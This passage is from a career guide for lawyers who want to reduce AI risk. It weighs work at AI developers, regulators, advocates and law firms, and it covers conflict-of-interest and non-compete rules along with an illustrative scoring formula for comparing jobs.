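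British lawyers are close to several of these employers because GovAI has an office in London, LawAI has one in Cambridge and the AI Security Institute is part of the British government. For a lawyer in Kenya or Brazil, the main obstacle is which law they know. LawAI's American and European tracks expect fellows to have studied or practised the relevant law, although fellows may live elsewhere. Legal Frontiers rarely makes exceptions.

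One solution is to qualify abroad. Lawyers already admitted outside the United States can take the California bar exam without a second law degree, and taking the exam is much cheaper than doing an American master's in law.

The other option is to work on the law at home. South Korea's AI law, for instance, took effect in January 2026, and companies there need lawyers who can explain it. In countries without such a law, the barrister suggests checking how well existing rules on negligence, product liability and automated decisions would handle an AI accident, adapting a foreign proposal to local law, and pressing the bar association to train its members. A short report on one of these gaps would be a good first project, because a legislator in a smaller country may have no other analysis to read.

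## Should a safety-motivated lawyer work for a developer, a regulator or an advocate?

The specific job matters more than the type of employer. A lawyer who checks a developer's releases against its safety framework may do more to reduce catastrophic risk than an assistant attorney general who spends most days on phone scams. A lawyer who helps the same developer buy data and computing power probably increases that risk slightly. Still, each type of employer has typical strengths, and some jobs limit a lawyer's later career options much more than others.

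### Working for a developer

A developer's lawyers can hear about problems early. Anthropic's job advertisement *Product Counsel, Safety* describes the role as the "first-line legal contact" for incidents involving security, privacy or the behaviour of the company's AI. Legal teams can also be small, and one person's judgment counts for more in a small team than in a big bank's legal department. Aparna Sridhar, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, led roughly a dozen lawyers in June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era* (2026).

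But the lawyer serves the company, and good legal work usually helps it raise money, sign customers and train its next model sooner.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, thinks some jobs at frontier AI companies are among the best for reducing risk, even at a company that makes things worse overall. It favours safety research, information security, some governance work, and writing the policies under which a company releases models. It advises against most other jobs there unless the applicant really trusts the company's leaders, because those jobs mainly speed the company up. It last revised this advice substantially in August 2024.

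Legal work is on neither of 80,000 Hours' lists, and could belong on either. The safety counsel's job looks like one it would favour. Anthropic's *Frontier Counsel* advertisement is for a lawyer to advise the research and computing teams on data acquisition, among other things. A lawyer who clears a huge dataset for training may speed up a developer as much as a good engineer does, although this job also includes advice on regulation and risk.

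The main reasons that 80,000 Hours gives apply unevenly to lawyers:

| Reason | For or against | Does it apply to a lawyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models, information and colleagues | For | Yes, but the lawyer can't share what they learn |
| Rare knowledge of AI and its risks | For | Yes, especially early in a career |
| A chance to object or blow the whistle | For | Objecting, yes; confidentiality rules out most whistleblowing |
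| Speeding up dangerous AI | Against | It depends on the post |
| Colleagues change how you see the risks | Against | Perhaps more than for engineers, since lawyers argue the company's side for a living |
| High pay makes it hard to leave | Against | Yes |

80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

### Critics and defenders of working there

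The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* answers "No" to everyone who asks about joining a frontier lab. It argues that a person who wants to steer a lab from inside has to win a position of influence, avoid adopting the lab's outlook, push against its financial incentives, and withstand the backlash long enough to have an effect. It also questions whether insiders can warn others of danger, because labs keep the most sensitive information for senior staff and a whistleblower normally gets only one chance.

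The essay is about engineers, but its point about whistleblowing applies more strongly to lawyers, who owe the company confidentiality both as its counsel and under their contracts. Its point about steering applies a little less strongly, because a lawyer can sometimes tell executives that a plan is illegal, while an engineer can usually offer only an opinion.

A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* makes a different objection, that the advice encouraged ethically motivated people to join companies and so weakened independent criticism and advice to governments. No figures support this, but it is a real drawback that an applicant weighing a single job would tend to miss.

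Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former California judge who now runs Anthropic's policy work, said when he joined that governments had reached a "critical inflection point" in governing AI (*Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief*, San Francisco Daily Journal, 2026). That is a good reason to work on AI governance, but it doesn't show that a company is the best place to do so. Other defenders of working for a developer expect dangerous systems within a few years, and argue that this favours working at the few companies that build them. They add that a lawyer who later resigns will have more credibility with policymakers than one who never worked there.

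Insiders' public defences of working at AI companies warrant some scepticism. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses safety-minded people who join AI companies. Carlsmith isn't a lawyer and was speaking only for himself, but he disclosed that Anthropic's communications staff had seen the essay before it was published and before he had started work there.

### Working for a regulator

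The best argument for government work is that an assistant attorney general can demand OpenAI's incident logs, rather than just ask for them as an advocate might, and can go to court if the company refuses. This applies even to fairly junior lawyers, who often draft the demands.

The weakness is that superiors can change direction suddenly, as they did this year at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington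 Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

By June, administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Axios reported that Fall resigned in July, leaving the centre without a permanent director. A lawyer there could have done excellent work all year without having any of it published.

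State offices answer to different politicians, but their AI teams are often tiny. Colorado budgeted for less than half of one additional full-time position to enforce its new law.

### Working for an advocate

Advocates choose their cause and can usually say what they think. In a survey, AI safety leaders rated advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*. A nonprofit's general counsel may draft bills as well as keep the group within lobbying and charity law.

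Advocates need a legislature, a court or an attorney general to act, which can take years. California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024 and later vetoed. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025, after its sponsors limited its main duties to the largest companies and dropped mandatory outside audits. The advocates who worked on both bills helped pass SB 53, but so did the senator's staff, the governor's office and an expert panel, so nobody can say how much difference one lawyer made.

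Jobs are also scarce. 80,000 Hours suggests that people without relevant experience first spend a year in a legislator's office or in lobbying. It warns that a badly run meeting can lead other groups to lose their access to the same official.

### Private practice and donating

Law firms offer training, high pay and a view of several companies at once. A lawyer at a firm can do unpaid work for a safety group if the firm's clients allow it, or donate part of their salary.

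An eighth-year associate earning $435,000 on the Cravath scale could give away $150,000 a year, enough to pay a lawyer at the bottom of LASST's advertised salary range, and keep $285,000 before tax. A first-year associate who gives 10% of a $225,000 salary would cover only 15% of that lawyer's salary. In the United States, gifts to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible, so they cost the donor more.

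Donations help most if the nonprofit has good applicants whom it can't afford to hire, but 80,000 Hours has heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find strong candidates as they grow. An experienced litigator could ask a nonprofit whether it would rather have $150,000 a year or the litigator. Donors also need to keep giving as their expenses rise, and many people find that hard.

### A way to compare two jobs

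A rough score can show which beliefs a choice depends on:

score = 100 × C × M × D − H

- **C** is the chance that the lawyer handles an important safety decision in a given year, such as whether to release a model that failed a test.
- **M** is how far the lawyer can move that decision, measured as the fall in the chance of a dangerous outcome.
- **D** is how differently the replacement would act. It is 0% if the next candidate would achieve just as much and 100% if they would achieve nothing.
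- **H** is the harm done by helping the employer, in the same units as the rest of the score.

A score of 100 would mean that the lawyer alone changed one decision a year from a certain mistake to a safe choice. Real jobs will score far lower. The numbers below are invented. The last column repeats the developer job with one estimate changed.

| | Safety counsel at a developer | Enforcement lawyer for a state | Safety counsel, if the replacement is more similar |
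|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of handling a decision (C) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| How far the lawyer can move it (M) | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| How differently the replacement would act (D) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Benefit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harm (H) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **1.5** | **1.0** | **0.5** |

The developer job comes out ahead at first. If the company would otherwise hire someone who cares nearly as much about safety, D falls to 20% and the state job comes out ahead. The two jobs tie when D is 30%. They also tie if the developer's H rises from 0.5 to 1, even with D at 40%.

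So a lawyer who can't say whether D is closer to 20% or 40% doesn't know which of these jobs is better. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It also points out that a job offer suggests the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. Lawyers therefore shouldn't dismiss H on the grounds that somebody else would do the same work.

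The score is more useful for choosing interview questions than for making the final decision. An applicant could ask a developer whether a lawyer attended the last release meeting and what changed as a result, or ask an attorney general's office how many of its lawyers worked on AI last year. The score leaves out what the job teaches and which later jobs it makes possible or impossible.

### What makes a choice hard to reverse?

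**Former clients.** Model Rule 1.9's ban on switching sides extends to any matter "substantially related" to the lawyer's old work. The comments in Washington Courts' *RPC 1.9 Duties to Former Clients* give the example of a lawyer who obtained environmental permits for a shopping centre. That lawyer can't later represent neighbours opposing the centre's rezoning on environmental grounds, but can defend one of its tenants against eviction.

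By the same reasoning, a lawyer who reviewed a chatbot's release can't represent a family suing over that chatbot. The lawyer could probably sue the company over a model it built years later, because confidential facts can become obsolete. General knowledge of a company's strategies and staff doesn't by itself disqualify a former in-house lawyer, according to McGuireWoods' *ABA-415*, which summarises an American Bar Association opinion.

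A conflict can also spread to the lawyer's new colleagues, and the law firm Stinson warns that in-house departments often lack the systems law firms use to catch such conflicts. The problem would be worse for a safety nonprofit with two or three lawyers. If it hired OpenAI's former counsel, it might have to screen the new lawyer from a case against OpenAI or withdraw from the case.

A lawyer's duty of **confidentiality** continues after the work ends. Former counsel may use information against an old client once it is generally known, but the ban on disclosing it never expires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*. So if a newspaper reports a failed safety test, the lawyer who advised on it still can't confirm the story.

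**Government lawyers** face narrower limits. Rule 1.11 bars them from later representing a client in a matter in which they took part "personally and substantially", unless the agency consents. A "matter" normally means something with specific parties, such as an investigation or a contract. The rule doesn't cover every subject the lawyer worked on, because the government needs to attract good lawyers, according to the comments to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Special Conflicts of Interest for Former and Current Government Officers and Employees*. A lawyer who helped write Colorado's AI rules could therefore advise companies on them, subject to the agency's own conflict rules. A lawyer who investigated OpenAI couldn't defend it in that investigation, but their new firm could if it kept them out of the case and notified the agency.

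The rule also applies to lawyers who enter government. A former OpenAI lawyer could join the California attorney general's office but would have to stay out of any case they had worked on, unless the necessary consents were given. A government lawyer also can't negotiate for a job with a company that is a party to a case they are substantially working on.

Owning shares in a developer causes problems with later employers who need independent staff, such as governments and outside evaluators, the examples 80,000 Hours gives. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, so a lawyer with Anthropic shares would have to sell them or avoid the cases that made the job attractive. Anyone who joins a developer should keep enough savings elsewhere to be able to quit.

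**Reputation** is less predictable, because the same kind of experience can help someone in one country and disqualify them in another. Burns apparently lost the top job at the American testing centre because of work at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* notes that Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Can a developer stop its lawyers from joining a rival?

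Non-compete clauses usually can't stop a lawyer from changing employers. Many employers outside California use these clauses to bar staff from working for competitors for some time after they leave. But Rule 5.6 of the professional conduct rules forbids lawyers to offer or make an employment agreement that restricts a lawyer's right to practise afterwards, except one about retirement benefits. The comment in New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 5.6. Restrictions on Right To Practice* explains that such agreements limit lawyers' professional freedom and clients' freedom to choose a lawyer.

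The Illinois State Bar Association (ISBA)'s *Corporate legal department employment agreement with non-compete* (2023) concluded that the rule against non-competes for lawyers also protects in-house counsel. The American Bar Association and ethics bodies in Ohio and Nevada had already taken that view. Bloomberg Law reported that the clause in the Nevada case broke the rules even though the lawyer had signed it in return for a stock award. ISBA found one apparent exception, a Colorado trial court that upheld such a clause in 2017.

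California law voids non-competes for nearly all employees, so Rule 5.6 matters more elsewhere, for example to the lawyers Anthropic recruits in New York. The rule still lets an employer restrict work that isn't the practice of law, so a lawyer who takes a policy job at a developer should read the contract carefully. It also allows confidentiality agreements if they add nothing to a lawyer's professional duties. The contract in the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 858* included a clause to ensure this.

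Rule 5.6 also helps advocates because it covers settlements. A developer can't settle with a bereaved family on condition that the family's lawyer never sues the developer again.

### An order that keeps options open

An American law graduate who is unsure where to end up could begin with a clerkship or a law firm, move to government after about three years, and only then choose between a developer and an advocacy group.

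The law firm comes first because it trains beginners, helps to pay off student debt and may be hard to return to after a long absence. Government comes second because Rule 1.11 permits most later work, and because 80,000 Hours says that moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse. Developers come late because the lawyer's shares, broad confidentiality duties and association with the company's reputation all continue into the next job. Advocacy also comes late because a developer is unlikely to hire someone who has just sued it.

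A lawyer who wants to work for a developer and also do advocacy should decide which kind of advocacy. Experience inside a developer helps with advising legislators, but a lawyer who hopes to sue a developer over its safety practices shouldn't first work on those practices for that developer.

This order is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous systems soon. A 2027 graduate who spent three years at a firm and three in government would reach the final choice in 2033. 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon", and says that lawyers who learn about AI risk now can have "tremendous influence". Someone who agrees should take the best-scoring post they can get, even though it may close off others.

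This path also suits some people badly for practical reasons. A litigator with 15 years' experience doesn't need the early steps and could apply directly to an attorney general or a nonprofit. A parent with large debts may not be able to live on a government salary. Most federal jobs require citizenship, so a foreign lawyer in the United States may have to go straight from a firm to a developer or nonprofit that will sponsor a visa.
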